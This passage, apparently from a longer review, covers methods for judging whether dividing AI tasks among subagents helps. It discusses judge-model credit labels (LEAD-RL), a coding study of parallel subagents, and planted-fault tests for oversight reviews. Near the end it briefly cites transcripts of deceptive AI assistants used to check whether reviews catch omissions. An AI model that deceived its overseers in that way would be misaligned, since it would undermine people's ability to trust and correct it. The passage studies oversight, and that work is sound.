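Slicing identifies the steps that fed a result, including those that made it worse, such as a step that added a wrong figure to a total. It can also miss influence that passes through what the model reads rather than through the program's data. In one run, the proposer looked up a user's liked songs, created a playlist and added four of the songs by typing their ID numbers into new commands. The songs came from the lookup, but the program passed no data from it to those commands, so a slice would leave the lookup out.

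Reports written in prose leave no such trail, so *From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) uses a judge model to assess them. Its system, LEAD-RL, trains an orchestrator and its subagents together to answer hard questions by searching the web. Only a correct final answer is rewarded, but the judge first labels each subagent's report as helpful, neutral or harmful. A subagent with a helpful report is not blamed when the team does badly, and one with a harmful report gets no credit when the team does well. Subagents with neutral reports share the team's result either way.

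On BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online, LEAD-RL answered 73.49% of questions correctly, compared with 71.00% when credit for the team's result was shared equally and 72.50% for the same model before reinforcement learning. Its longest path took 244 steps per question, compared with 323 with shared credit. This reduction in steps is clearer than the gain in accuracy, because the 2.49-point lead over shared credit is only about 1.4 times its standard error if the runs on BrowseComp's 1,266 questions are treated as separate samples.

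The judge does not measure whether a report changed the answer. It is given the question, the correct answer, and the subagent's instructions, report and evidence, but not what the orchestrator did with the report, so it can label a report helpful even if the orchestrator ignored it. A replacement test could check the labels by rerunning the orchestrator with a neutral report in place of one labeled helpful. The judge model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, also graded the final answers as correct or incorrect, so any consistent mistake it makes could affect both the training and the measured result.

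### Testing the division itself

None of these methods establishes that dividing the task was worthwhile. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, tested this directly. A coding agent had to build whole programs from a specification, and they varied only whether it could delegate work to parallel subagents. The top-level result was the share of hidden tests that the finished program passed. They drew 30 tasks at random from each of two benchmarks:

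| Benchmark and model | One agent | With subagents | Cost with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | 3.8 times |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | 3.2 times |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | 3.1 times |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | 2.6 times |

Subagents helped a little in every row, but at equal cost a single agent did as well or better. One task accounts for more than half of the gain in the last row. With GPT-5.6 Sol on ProgramBench, two runs of the same setup on the same task differed by about 7 points on average. When Lyu and colleagues repeated the comparison, the apparent effect of subagents changed direction on 10 of the 30 tasks.

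Subagents helped more on hard ProgramBench tasks, where the agent had to rebuild a program and could run the original. Lyu and colleagues suspected that the gain came from extra checking. To test this, they told a single agent without subagents to try out the original program thoroughly first, and to compare its own version with the original before finishing.

On 16 hard tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 56.4% alone. Subagents raised the score by 8.8 points and the cost by 275%, while the instruction raised the score by 6.7 points and the cost by 50%. The instruction therefore provided much of the average benefit of dividing the work. Its effect was uneven, with a median gain of 1.3 points, compared with 4.9 for subagents. The instruction did not help the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, which already checked its work for longer.

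Dividing the work also caused failures. In one attempt to rebuild the programming language Lua, the main agent wrote the core and nine subagents each wrote one standard library. This version failed 76 tests that the single agent's version passed. Of those tests, 69 needed a record of which functions were running. The libraries had to share this record with the core, but no agent was assigned to provide it. Each setup was run only once, but the omission is clearly one that only a test of the whole program could expose.

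### When nobody can measure the result

The result of a replacement test depends on the replacement used. An expert's output may be unlike anything the later parts normally receive, and they may handle it badly for that reason alone. Sampling replacements from the part being tested keeps the test closer to normal use. Picking the highest-scoring of many samples favours outputs that the score overrates, but so does training, so a drop in $G$ at this point is a useful warning.

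The scorer may also share the model's errors. Lyu and colleagues traced 15 cases in long multi-agent runs where an edit to code that every input passes through broke other features. In 14 of them, the agent ran its own checks after the edit, but none of these checks used an input that the program now rejected. One agent building a compiler added a rule that rejected a line break after quoted text, although every line that imports another file ends that way. The agent then ran 27 checks, all on one-line programs, which missed the error that the hidden tests later found.

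A more basic problem is that all these tests require values of $G$, which people cannot get in the cases where they most need oversight. Sometimes they can get a few with a lot of work, as when two people read each of 40 novels to rate the models' summaries. But with 40 unpaired tasks per version and a success rate near 60%, a test can reliably detect only an improvement of more than 25 percentage points. It could therefore catch a disastrous decomposition, but it is far too insensitive to choose between two reasonable ones.

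Testing on tasks with known answers takes less work. The city official could run the review on old transit designs whose problems have since come to light. This would give real values of $G$, but for different tasks, which are often easier than the ones that need oversight. Results from easier tasks can be misleading. In Jia and Mu's experiment, planted mistakes reached the answer about ten times as often on the hardest set of problems as on the easiest. Running the test at several levels of difficulty would at least show whether performance gets worse as the tasks become more like the ones that need oversight.

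The official could also plant a fault, such as removing the emergency exits from the plans for one interchange, and then order the usual review. The official knows what the review should say about the exits, so nobody has to be able to judge the whole design. This is one of the few ways to detect an omission. The transcripts of deceptive assistants allowed the same kind of check, because the researchers knew which assistants were deceptive and could see that a list of gardening questions left out what mattered.

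Catching a planted fault provides evidence only about faults like it. If a review misses 10% of such faults, it has about a 4% chance of catching 30 in a row ($0.9^{30}$), so 30 catches in a row are good evidence that it misses fewer than 10%. Showing that it misses fewer than 1% takes about 300 catches in a row. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that experiments checking faithfulness tests against a known truth are similarly tied to the tasks and constructions that researchers chose.

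The official can plant only the faults they think of, and any danger they overlook is likely to be missing from their decomposition too. The test is stronger if the faults are planted by someone else who hasn't seen how the task is divided.
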